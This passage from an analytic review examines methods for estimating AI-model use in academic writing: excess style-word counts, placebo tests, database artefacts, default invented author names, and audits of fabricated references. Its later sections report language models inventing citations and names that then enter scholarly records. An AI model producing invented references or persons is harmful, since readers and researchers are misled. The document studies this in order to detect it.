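The last result is impossible, so this kind of polishing could not have made the verb so common even if every author had used it. The other results differ from each other and are also uncertain. The 27% comes from only 100 abstracts, so it is compatible with a true rate between 19% and 36%, and the implied prevalence could be anywhere from 52% to more than 100%.

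Using an out-of-date model as the reference can mislead even more. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, used the Korean verb for "contribute" in 77% of the short abstracts it wrote, compared with 5% or 6% for two OpenAI models from 2026. The verb appeared in 7.8% of real abstracts in 2026, about 2.9 percentage points more than expected. A researcher using GPT-4o mini as the reference would estimate from this verb that models had processed about 4% of abstracts, well below the minimum estimated from *sisahada*.

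Using many words makes the estimate less dependent on any one word, but researchers still have to choose models and prompts to generate the reference text. Published estimates differ widely. An earlier version of the study by Liang and colleagues estimated that models had modified up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts in early 2024. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta estimated about 35% for the same field. Lee points out that their figure depends on using one model's response to one revision prompt as the reference. The excess-word method doesn't require choosing a model or prompt because it uses no model-generated text, but it gives only a minimum estimate.

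### Guarding against false excess

A lower bound is only as good as its baseline, and a word can exceed its projection for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers can see how often this happens with a placebo test, in which they run the whole procedure on a year before ChatGPT, when the true answer was practically zero. Kobak and colleagues did this for earlier years and found no word with a difference above one point between 2013 and 2019. Lee also varied how far ahead the projection reached, since errors grow with distance. The figures below are the largest excess of any style word, in percentage points:

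| Baseline years | Year measured | Years ahead | All style words | Words at least 1.5 times as common as expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 2022 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2018–2020 | 2022 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 2017–2019 | 2022 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 2017–2018 | 2022 | 4 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| 2018–2022 | 2026 | 4 | 16.1 | 16.1 |

The false excess of 6.3 points came from a verb meaning "be the same", which was in about a quarter of abstracts. A small relative drift in such a common word looks like a large difference, so Lee ignores words whose ratio is below 1.5. With that restriction, the excess of *sisahada* in 2026 is about seven times the largest false signal from a projection of the same length. The comparison is not exact, because the data began in 2017 and the placebo therefore had only two baseline years, while the real measurement had five.

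Placebo tests also expose faults in the data. In one early run, a phrase meaning "conclusion and suggestions" appeared at 33 times its expected frequency before ChatGPT existed, because some journals had begun to divide abstracts into sections and used the phrase as a heading. Kobak and colleagues had to remove copyright notices and similar text from 286,744 PubMed abstracts, since when a journal starts adding a standard sentence, the words in it can appear to be in excess.

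Changes in which journals a database covers can have the same effect. If a database adds education journals, the word "teaching" becomes more frequent even if nobody writes differently. Lee therefore kept only the 1,853 of 2,282 journals that had at least five abstracts in both the baseline and the later period. When he used only the 1,238 journals present in every year, the excess of *sisahada* was 17.1 points, so new journals had not caused it. The precaution was not enough for a smaller collection of Vietnamese abstracts. The placebo test gave a false excess of 9.1 points for a phrase meaning "this article", compared with a largest excess of 3.7 points in 2025. Lee gave no estimate of prevalence for Vietnamese.

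Choosing words and measuring them on the same texts can also inflate the estimate, because some of the words that rose most will have risen by chance. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, applied the excess-word method to 149,452 engineering abstracts from 2000 to 2025. They adjusted their word sets to maximize the gap between 2022 and 2024, then reported that gap, 15.3% on average, as their estimate for 2024. They also used the sets' actual 2022 frequency as the baseline instead of projecting it forward to 2024, although they note that many of the words were already becoming more common. Both choices push the estimate up. Kobak and colleagues also chose and measured their word sets on the same abstracts, but they had more than a million abstracts a year, so chance has much less influence on their estimate.

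The remedy is to choose the words on one part of the data and measure them on another. Lee randomly split the Korean journals in half, ranked the words in one half and measured the excess in the other. The excess for 2026 was 16.3 points, almost the same as for the whole collection. This rules out a lucky choice of word, but not a fashion that spread through all Korean journals, because that would appear in both halves.

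Document frequency can cause a slight overestimate, because any given word is more likely to appear in an abstract with a more varied vocabulary. The average Korean abstract had 87 different words in 2022 and 98 in 2026, although its length hardly changed. Adjusting for this lowers the 16.1 points to 13.8. The adjustment may be too large, since AI models could have caused the extra variety.

### The objection that word counts are not calibrated

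According to Lee's summary, a 2026 letter in *PNAS* by Topaz and Bahl argues that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how common model use is and cannot support conclusions about what drives that use. The letter was evidently responding to a study by K. Siler, who had linked signs of model use in journal articles to institutions and regions, and who published a reply. To calibrate word counts, researchers would need to check them against a large body of published papers whose authors had truthfully recorded what a model did to each one. Lee knows of no such record for the Korean abstracts.

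Lee replies that a lower bound needs no calibration. This is correct, because the sorting argument never uses the rate at which models produce a word. But the argument does need a sound projection and stable human vocabulary, and placebo tests can check only the projection. Lee treats prevalence estimates based on generated abstracts as scenarios, each showing what the excess would mean if all authors used models in one particular way.

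The reply does not rescue comparisons between groups. Kobak and colleagues found lower bounds of about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Rearranging the one-word formula shows how little this may say about who uses models more:

excess = π × (s − q)

Two countries with the same rate of AI use can show different excess word frequencies if their researchers edit the output differently. Suppose that researchers in both use models for 40% of their abstracts. In one country they leave the output alone, and a set of markers is 50 points more common in the processed abstracts than in others, which gives an excess of 20 points. In the other they delete phrases that sound like a chatbot, so the gap is only 12.5 points and the excess is 5. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers of English may be better at noticing and removing unnatural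 words. They argue that true use may be closer to their highest bounds, which are above 30% and in line with surveys of researchers. That would follow if most of the variation came from editing, but the word counts are equally compatible with real differences in use.

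## What word counts show in academic writing

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that by December 2025 AI models had written or edited part of 89% of new biomedical papers. Their paper follows up the PubMed study that gave a lower bound of 13.5% for 2024. The new figure is much higher partly because it covers a later month and full papers instead of abstracts, and partly because the researchers changed the formula.

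### How the 89% estimate works

The study used 1,194,287 English-language papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full texts. All of them dated from 2017 to 2025 and had an introduction, methods, results and discussion. The researchers took the 379 style words from the earlier study, formed sets of them, and projected from 2018–2022 what share of papers would contain at least one word from each set. They then calculated

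prevalence = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (100% − expected share)

The first bracket is the excess frequency. The second is the share of papers that would have contained none of the words if AI models did not exist. The formula therefore gives the fraction of those papers that now contain at least one. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%, which gives (50 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33) = 17 ÷ 67, or 25%.

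This is the one-word mixture formula with the models' own rate set at 100%, so 25% is a minimum. Assuming a rate of 100% is much safer with a large set of words, because a model has to use only one of them. The researchers tried sets of different sizes and kept the one that gave the highest estimate, excluding any with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points. In a simulation with known prevalence, the method's estimate was within two percentage points of the true value.

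The simulation gave all authors the same vocabulary, but real authors differ. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained a word from the list used for comparing countries, but only 79% of papers from elsewhere did. Papers without these words therefore come disproportionately from the second group, which also has the higher estimate of AI use, at 72% against 37% in 2025. The formula uses only papers that would otherwise have lacked the words, so it gives that group extra weight. Averaging the two groups' estimates, weighted by number of papers, gives about 61%, whereas applying the formula to the whole collection with the same list gives 68%. The comparison is rough, because the paper counts cover all years since 2017, but it suggests that the 89% estimate is somewhat too high. The word list dates from 2024 and misses newer words typical of AI writing, which would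 make the estimate too low.

The national estimates are less reliable than the overall one. They are 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom, but British authors already used at least one of the words in 91% of papers before ChatGPT. Because only 9% of papers used none of them, an error of one percentage point in the expected share would change the British estimate by about ten points.

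The 89% also refers to model text anywhere in a paper. To compare parts of different lengths, Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the calculation on random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract:

| Part of the paper | Median length in words | Estimate for the whole part, December 2025 | Estimate for a 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 248 | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 595 | 63% | 59% |
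| Methods | 1,270 | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 1,852 | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 1,179 | 78% | 68% |
| All four sections together | 5,156 | 89% | 40% |

A passage from a discussion section was about twice as likely to show signs of language model use as one from a methods section. For whole papers, the estimates were 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. Surveys suggest similar levels of use. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used AI to help with writing.

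### Other publishers and fields

Siler's study in *PNAS* is larger and less specialised. According to Lee, it covers 7.3 million articles from four publishers. It found signs of AI in 12% of articles in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. Siler compared how densely papers used marker words before and after 2022, and estimated AI use from how little the two distributions overlapped. Holzwarth and colleagues object that this works only if AI-edited papers never have the same density of marker words as human ones. Some do, and the calculation counts them as human, so the estimate is too low. This could explain part of the gap between the 57% and 77% estimates for 2025, although the two studies also cover different journals.

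Thelwall and Kousha's *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) is the best source on differences between fields. They searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms, most of them from earlier studies. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of articles containing "enhance" rose from 28.1% to 65.3%, and the share containing "underscoring" rose from 0.4% to 17.2%. Averaged over all 80 terms, the rise was 12 percentage points in the journal *Information*, 11 in *Sustainability*, 10 in *Education*, 4 in *Viruses* and 2 in *Universe*, a physics journal. Thelwall and Kousha suggest that models may handle formulas and precise definitions badly, which would discourage physicists from using them.

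These averages can rank journals but do not estimate prevalence, because it is hard to tell from a rise of 12 points per term how many articles involved a model. They also favour journals with long articles, which are more likely to contain any given term. For single words, Thelwall and Kousha report that if models caused the entire increase, 97% of the 2025 articles containing "underscores" had the word because of a model. The figure for "enhance" is only 57%, so a reviewer who suspects an author of using a model because of that word would often be wrong.

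### Several answers from the same Korean abstracts

The choice of formula and words can matter more than the data. Lee applied several methods to Korean abstracts from January to August 2026 and got results from 16.1% to 81.1%. Apart from the first, all the results below come from the half of the journals that Lee set aside for measurement:

| Words counted | Observed share | Expected share | Calculation | Result |
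|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sisahada*, "suggest" | 21.4% | 5.3% | difference | 16.1% |
| 47 rare style words | 60.1% | 27.0% | difference | 33.0% |
| The same 47 words | 60.1% | 27.0% | difference ÷ 73.0% | 45.3% |
| 114 style words | about 91.5% | 69.5% | difference ÷ 30.5% | 72.1% |
| A larger set | 98.9% | 94.0% | difference ÷ 6.0% | 81.1% |

If the projection is sound and human vocabulary is stable, 16.1% and 33.0% are both lower bounds on the share of abstracts that a model wrote or edited. The 16.1% bound is weaker because it misses every abstract in which the model used other words.

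The 72.1% figure is an estimate from Holzwarth and colleagues' formula. The formula also assumes that every abstract written or edited with a model contains at least one of the 114 words, and that the remaining authors use these words as often as all authors used to. The true share is higher if some of the model-assisted abstracts contain none of the words, and lower if the people who now use AI are mostly those who seldom used such words before.

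Lee used the same abstracts to choose the size of the set and to calculate the 81.1% estimate, which can inflate an estimate. The 81.1% is also sensitive to error because it is based on an excess of 4.9 points. A one-point error in the expected share would change it by about three points, compared with 0.9 points for the 72.1% estimate.

Lee also tested whether the lower bound of 33.0% could reflect new research topics. Three language models sorted the 47 words into style and topic, and all three classed only 12 as style. Those 12 words still give an excess of 14.7 points, and some of the drop is inevitable with about a quarter as many words. In a second test, Lee paired each 2026 abstract with the earlier abstract from the same journal that had the most similar title. The 2026 abstracts were 34.1 points more likely to contain one of the 47 words, almost exactly the same difference as without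 matching. However, most of the matched titles were not very similar, so this is weak evidence against a change of topic.

One word, *gujojeok* ("structural"), does not fit the explanation well. It rose from 2.4% of abstracts in 2022 to 15.1% in 2026, the third-largest increase in the study, but none of the five models that Lee tested used it in more than 6% of abstracts under any instructions. Korean researchers may be using other tools that produce it more often, or they may have started using it more themselves. The 16.1% and 33.0% figures do not depend on this word. But if people are responsible for its increase, they may also be responsible for part of the others.

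Most of the articles also have an English abstract. For these, the same method, using the best single English word, gives a lower bound of 13.2% for 2024 and 34.3% for 2026, compared with 3.5% and 16.1% for Korean. The English abstracts began to change in 2023 and the Korean ones in late 2024, which suggests that many authors first used models for the language they knew less well. The change in Korean was not simply a by-product of the change in English, because among articles whose English abstracts contained none of 47 English markers, the share with a Korean marker still rose from 25% in 2022 to 47% in 2026.

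### Markers that rise and fall

A list of markers goes out of date quickly. Lee tracked 33 well-known English AI words, including "delve" and "intricate", in the English abstracts. At least one of them appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2022, 41% in 2025 and 32% in 2026. For a second list of words, chosen because they had become more common by 2026, such as "foundational" and "merely", the share rose from 10% to 49% and then to 64%. A researcher with only the older list would have concluded that AI use was falling.

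The Korean markers changed in the same way. *Giyeohada*, "contribute", fell from 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026, while *dansunhada*, "mere", rose from 7.4% to 12.3%. New models are a likely cause. EXAONE 3.5, which the Korean company LG released in December 2024, used "contribute" in 72% of the abstracts it wrote, nearly as often as GPT-4o mini from the same year. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, used it in only 20%, and OpenAI's 2026 models used it even less. How often a model uses the word seems to depend more on when it was released than on who made it, but five models are too few to establish this. Words chosen because they peaked in 2024 would also tend to become somewhat less common even without new models.

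In the articles Thelwall and Kousha studied, 30 of the 80 terms became less common in 2025. "Delve" fell from 4.9% to 2.1%, but "underscore" rose from 11.7% to 21.0%. Authors could produce such differences by avoiding words they recognize as signs of AI, even if the models didn't change.

Lee's Vietnamese comparison shows a later and weaker rise. *Nhấn mạnh*, "emphasise", appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2025, 11.3 times its expected frequency. No word in the placebo test exceeded 4.0 times its expected frequency, so the increase is unlikely to be noise. But its excess in percentage points is within the range of the false excesses in that test, so it cannot be used to estimate prevalence. Vietnamese researchers may have adopted chatbots later, or found the early ones poor at Vietnamese. The collection is also so small that Lee could have missed an earlier rise.

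### What has not changed much

Language models can edit many papers without changing science much. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health and the life sciences. They grouped common English words into 14,484 families, such as "underscore" with "underscores", and looked for changes in each family's frequency trend in 2022. Usage surged for 796 families (including "establish" and "underscore"), rose and then fell for 71, and declined for 199 (including "good" and "happen"). The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics.

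Bekkerman and colleagues call the affected vocabulary negligible beside the tens of millions of distinct words in the papers. That comparison understates the change, because they tested only the 14,484 word families, of which 7% changed. Their evidence that little changed is stronger for other features of the papers. The variety of words within 50-word stretches showed no significant change of trend in any field. Scientific terms continued to become more common, and computer science papers continued to adopt a standard set of sections, as they had since 2015.

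Health and life science papers seemed to converge on fewer topics after 2022, but much of this apparent convergence disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases used in licences, contributor lists and similar notices. However, reference lists in these two fields did grow faster than before, as did teams of co-authors in Asia in computer science.

These results are compatible with the 89%, because someone who asks a model to polish a paper may keep the same experiment, sections and figures. The study also has only three years of data after 2022, so it could easily miss a gradual change. In Lee's Korean abstracts, for example, the number of different words per abstract grew mostly in 2025 and 2026.

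Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026) also studied scientific vocabulary in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, using abstracts from 2010 to 2025 on arXiv, a preprint server. They measured how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest, and how quickly new words appear as more text accumulates. Both measures changed only slightly after 2022. The lists of most frequent words changed more, with more words entering them each year in 2023 and 2024 than before. AI editing could cause this, but so could new research topics. For example, "language" would become more frequent as more researchers worked on language models, even if they wrote their abstracts without AI.

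### How databases distort the counts

Marker words can appear more common in either abstracts or full texts, depending on how they are counted. Thelwall and Kousha counted the documents containing each word and found the average marker in about ten times as many full texts as abstracts, but a full paper is some twenty times as long as its abstract. Bekkerman and colleagues measured occurrences per million words and found surging words about twice as often in abstracts as in the body of papers. The choice between abstracts and full texts also affects comparisons between journals. *Vaccines* ranked 27th of 73 MDPI journals for the rise of marker terms in abstracts, but 50th for full texts.

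Results also vary by type of article. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found a form of "underscore" in 44% of biomedical reviews from 2025 and 27.9% of case reports. Reviews are much longer, which may account for the difference. Relative to 2022, the word had become about ten times as common in reviews and 25 times as common in case reports.

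A change in the mix of journals can distort an estimate of AI use as well as the count of a topic word. In an early version of their PubMed study, Kobak and colleagues found an excess of 6% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* and 33% in South Korean papers in the journal *Sensors*. Suppose a database contained only these two kinds of paper, and the share from *Sensors* rose from 10% to 20% in a year. The overall excess would rise from 8.7% to 11.4% even if nobody wrote any differently. In Lee's Korean data, most of the increase was within journals. *Sisahada* became more common in 91% of the 482 journals with enough abstracts to compare.

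Databases also take time to fill. When Lee collected the data, the index contained only 329 usable abstracts for August 2026, against a monthly average of about 4,600. Korean journals publish in fixed months, so an incomplete year contains a different set of journals from a full one. Lee's first download had a similar gap in 2021, with 94% of that year's abstracts coming from January to March. Filling the gaps raised the lower bound for 2025 by 1.1 points. Comparing only January to July of each year barely changed the main result. *Sisahada* appeared in 21.0% of abstracts in 2026 instead of 21.5%. Even a complete index dates papers by publication, so an abstract from early 2026 may reflect how its authors used models in 2025.

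Word counts can contain errors that readers can't see. Thelwall and Kousha report that "moreover" appeared in 3.9% of articles in 2021 and 2.0% in 2025, and suggest that models are making such words less common in academic English. Both figures are implausibly low for a word that opens so many academic sentences. The search may have missed the capitalized "Moreover", which would explain the low figures. If so, the decline may be limited to "moreover" in mid-sentence.

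Punctuation is even easier to lose when databases copy abstracts. Many readers regard em dashes as a sign of AI, but PubMed, the physician's usual source, is unsuitable for counting them. Czuma (2026), in *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, compared 4,000 papers from 2024 with their abstracts in four bibliographic databases. Of the 2,113 abstracts with dashes, curly quotation marks or similar characters, PubMed preserved at least one of these characters in only 12. In the rest, it replaced them with plain keyboard characters. OpenAlex preserved at least one in 34% of abstracts, Semantic Scholar in 96% and Crossref in 98%. However, Crossref had no abstract for a quarter of the papers, including every one from Elsevier and the American Chemical Society.

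An earlier informal analysis found that em dashes roughly doubled in ecology abstracts from OpenAlex between 2021 and 2025. If OpenAlex had preserved more of them in later years, the count would have risen without any change in the writing. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, therefore used full texts from medRxiv, a medical preprint server whose files retain the character. Among 69,632 discussion sections, the share containing an em dash was 4.2% before ChatGPT's release and 11.6% afterwards. The share stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025.

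Czuma had registered the analysis in advance, along with two placebo tests. Splitting the years before ChatGPT at June 2021 gave a difference of only 0.13 percentage points, so the dash was not already becoming much more common. Its use also hardly increased in acknowledgements and data availability statements, where it would have risen too if medRxiv's conversion software had begun to insert dashes.

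## Following invented names and references through scholarly records

Invented scientists and articles, unlike the words that models favour, should hardly appear in scholarly records at all, so even a few cases are informative. But it is hard to show that a person or article doesn't exist, and that a model invented it.

### Default names on the web

Brzozowski and Chung prompted each model family to find its default names, then searched for those names on Google, keeping up to 200 results per query. They collected 515 pages for Claude's Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, 714 for Gemini's Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova, and 816 for Elara Voss. The title or description included both names in 89% of the Vasquez and Chen pages, and Voss's name in 100% of the Voss pages.

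These figures do not measure how common the names are on the web. The researchers searched for the names, so a high match rate was almost guaranteed, and the totals depend on how many queries they ran and where they stopped reading the results. The figures therefore do not show whether Elara Voss is more common than the Claude pair.

The searches are more useful as a source of examples. One example was the staff page of a supposed therapy practice in Toronto, which listed an Elena Vasquez and an Amara Okonkwo and loaded their portraits from a stock photo library. Real people have these names, so Brzozowski and Chung looked for someone with the stated name, field and employer. They found no such person in any case they document.

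Even a page that names an invented person may involve no model. A website component sold in the Framer marketplace comes with sample customer reviews, including one from an Elena Vasquez. Anyone who installs it and forgets to replace the samples publishes her name, so a count of pages naming her would partly measure the component's popularity. Press coverage can also lower the count. According to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, a company selling AI-generated medical research as human work removed its founder, Elena Vasquez, from its site after the outlet wrote about the company.

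### ResearchGate and the control group

Brzozowski and Chung ran 36 searches of ResearchGate, a network where researchers post their papers. After removing duplicates and authors they could trace to a real person, they had 436 publication records. Some came from a profile under the name Mei-Lin Zhang, which had 35 papers and no citations. The papers ranged from software security to oil refining, and one on farming listed both Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez as co-authors.

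To check whether any set of surnames would show the same growth, the researchers also searched for six ordinary surnames with similar geographic origins. This was a sensible idea, but the two searches were unequal:

| | Default surnames | Ordinary surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Vasquez, Chen, Okafor or Okonkwo, Thorne, Petrova, Voss | Ramirez, Liu, Eze, Fletcher, Ivanova, Weber |
| Queries | 36, using full names and pairs of surnames | 15, using pairs of surnames |
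| Results kept per query | up to 30 | up to 10 |
| Largest possible total | 1,080 | 150 |
| Pages found per month | rising to 62 in April 2026 | 2 to 11 throughout |

Over the 28 months from January 2024 to April 2026, 150 pages average about five a month, so the line for ordinary surnames could never have been high. The difference in height between the two lines therefore means little. The difference in shape is better evidence, since only the pages with default surnames were concentrated in recent months. Brzozowski and Chung argue that Google's preference for newer pages cannot explain this, because they ran both searches in the same session. That would follow if both searches had gone equally deep into the results, but the searches for default names went deeper. If obscure new uploads tend to appear on the second and third pages of results, only those searches could have found them.

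The paper also claims that the dates on these records reliably show when particular models were in use. In that case, each name should have become more common after its own model was released. Instead, all six surnames rose together in December 2025. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that this rules out the release of any one model as the immediate cause, and suggest that many producers of fake papers started up at about the same time. If so, the seven months between Claude Sonnet 4's release and the rise, which they interpret as a lag, may have little to do with Sonnet 4.

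The paper on farming is dated October 2024, but the oldest Claude versions that Brzozowski and Chung tested came out in May 2025. They take ResearchGate's dates to be upload dates. If so, some earlier model probably used the name as well, and the name doesn't show that a paper came from one of the newer models. Otherwise, the uploader may have chosen the date. Only 239 of the 436 records had a date at all.

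### One operation on Zenodo

The researchers searched Zenodo for two journal titles, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. They found 1,661 records and excluded six genuine papers, which had identifiers from their publisher. The other 1,655 had stated publication dates between 2020 and 2023.

Each record has a DOI, a permanent identifier that Zenodo obtains from the registry DataCite. The uploader supplies the publication date, but the registry automatically records when the DOI became active, as DataCite's *What is the difference between the "created", "registered" and "published" date* explains. The DOIs of 99% of the records became active in March or April 2026. Brzozowski and Chung call the gap between the two dates proof of deliberate backdating.

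The gap alone proves only that the records are new. A scientist who uploads her 2021 article in 2026 creates the same gap, and Crossref's *Trying to determine publication year, month, date* notes a similar gap for works published well before that registry opened in 2002. To prove a claimed date false, a researcher has to show that the article did not appear in the claimed journal at that time.

*Journal of Functional Materials* does exist, although Brzozowski and Chung say that neither journal does because neither title has an exact match in Crossref. It is the English title of the Chinese journal *Gongneng Cailiao*, according to Researcher.Life's *Check if your research matches the topics covered in Gongneng Cailiao*, and Oriprobe's *Journal of Functional Materials* lists the contents of its issues under that title. Their paper mentions the Chinese journal but gives its English name as *Functional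 Materials*. It also describes a website that publishes papers under the longer title and claims the Chinese journal's serial number. University of Turku's *The pitfalls of publishing* calls a site that copies a real journal's name and number a hijacked journal. The researchers' rule would have counted a genuine *Gongneng Cailiao* article as fake if it had been uploaded without a publisher's DOI.

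Few of the 1,655 can be genuine articles. Uploads jumped from one or two a month to 991 in March 2026 and 666 in April, although those two figures add up to slightly more than the stated total. Eight authors with Italian-sounding names had exactly 17 papers each, perhaps because a program was working through a fixed list of names. Comparing the claimed volumes and issues with the Chinese journal's tables of contents would identify any genuine articles.

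The same regularities suggest that one person or group uploaded nearly everything. If so, the 1,655 records are evidence of one decision to run a program, and we can infer almost nothing from the steep rise about how many people are doing this. Counting uploaders would be more informative than counting records. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, and Brzozowski and Chung stress that they had not searched for her. But they had taken the two journal titles from papers they found by searching for default names, so her appearance is weaker confirmation than it seems.

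### Showing that a reference is invented

Invented references come from many more authors. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain, in which most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了* that the commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs into formatted references and had not checked the result. An invented reference therefore doesn't show that the author had no real source.

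*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with corrupted details, but the boundary is awkward. Fortune (2026) describes cases from the AI conference NeurIPS in which some references blended the titles and authors of several real papers, and others only expanded an author's initial into the wrong first name. People also expand initials incorrectly, so most audits count a reference as invented only if its title cannot be found anywhere.

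In May 2026 Maxim Topaz and colleagues published an audit of this kind in *The Lancet*. It covered about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that had an identifier, in steps that CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* sets out:

1. They retrieved the record belonging to the identifier and compared it with the details in the reference.
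2. They filtered out harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles, partly with a language model.
3. They searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If a title was in any of them, they recorded a reference error. If it was in none, they classed the reference as fabricated.

This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 by early 2026.

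Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of references the team reported. Human reviewers found that 91% of the final classifications were correct, which implies about 360 false alarms, or one for every 270,000 references checked.

Off-the-shelf tools are far less accurate than this. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five on 71 real references and 33 problematic ones. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the real ones. In a set of 1,000 references with three invented, a tool with those error rates would catch the three but also flag about 500 real ones. The test was small and used difficult documents, but even the tool with the fewest false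 alarms flagged 20 of the 71 real references.

### How many there are

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), SSRN (one for social science and law) and a sample of PubMed Central, and looked up the titles rather than judging references one by one. A first search left 4.9% unmatched. Removing news articles and other non-academic sources reduced this to 2.33%, and correcting badly extracted titles reduced it to 1.54%. They then ran a final search in Google Scholar.

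Many of the references still unmatched were real works missing from the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate from before 2023 as a baseline and treated only the excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They extended the trend to December and estimated 146,932 invented references for the year.

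PubMed Central is in both audits, and the results differ about twentyfold:

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | those with an identifier | all those with a usable academic title |
| What counts as invented | each title found in no database | unmatched titles above the earlier rate |
| Invented references in PubMed Central | 51.3 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, or about 0.013% of references | 0.27% of references in August 2025 |

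The percentage for Topaz and colleagues is based on an assumed 39 checked references per paper, the average for their whole collection. Much of the gap probably comes from the roughly 28 million references they did not check. An article that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a reference to it has one only if someone attached a false identifier or one belonging to another article. Invented references are therefore probably concentrated among those without identifiers. Practical Neurology also points out that the audit estimated how many of its findings were right but not how many cases it missed.

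Zhao and colleagues describe their figure as conservative because they allow for misspelt titles and do not count real titles with false authors. However, their method also counts references as invented when they become harder to match for other reasons, such as a shift towards very new papers or small journals. The unmatched rate was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, which serves as a placebo test, though the period is short. For biomedicine, the Lancet figure is best treated as a minimum and the higher figure as a plausible but less secure total.

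Smaller studies give firmer counts for single fields. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every 2024 and 2025 paper from three language technology conferences and found nearly 300 with an invented reference, half of them at the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 by hand, in 14 papers. At the largest conference it covered, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One confirmed case had a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, so a search by title would not have exposed it. *GhostCite* (2026) flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references from AI and security conferences, but these are only suspected cases, so the count is not comparable with the 30 confirmed in computing education.

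No single operation could account for most of these references. In the Lancet audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1. We would expect this pattern if many authors accepted a chatbot's suggestions without checking them. Exceptions include a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated.

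The cause of the increase is less certain. Topaz and colleagues could not tell model errors from the work of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts and may use models themselves. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). This supports the link to models but doesn't identify the source of any one reference.

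Proving that a reference is invented is also becoming harder. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Their check accepts a title if several papers cite it, so an invented reference will pass if enough authors copy it. An invented article with a Zenodo record would also pass. Few invented references are removed after publication. By the time of the Lancet audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

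### An error older than the models

A nonsense phrase that appears in model output can have originated elsewhere. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, but in *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Retraction Watch counted nearly two dozen articles that mention it or a "vegetative electron microscope". Research fraud investigators treated the phrase as a sign of paper mills.

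The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* gives a longer history. Digitising scientific texts from the 1950s produced the phrase by running unrelated words together. It reappeared in papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently because of an error in translating between Farsi and English. In 2025 researchers found that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could reproduce it, possibly because their training data included it through the web archive Common Crawl.

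The phrase is therefore not an AI-originated artifact in the way that Elara Voss is, although models may now be spreading it. The count of two dozen articles includes translation errors, copying and model output, and the text alone rarely shows which of these produced the phrase. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a paper retracted in 2024 had several authors in Iran, which fits a translation error at least as well as chatbot output. Another article now uses "scanning electron microscopy" instead, which is presumably what its authors meant.

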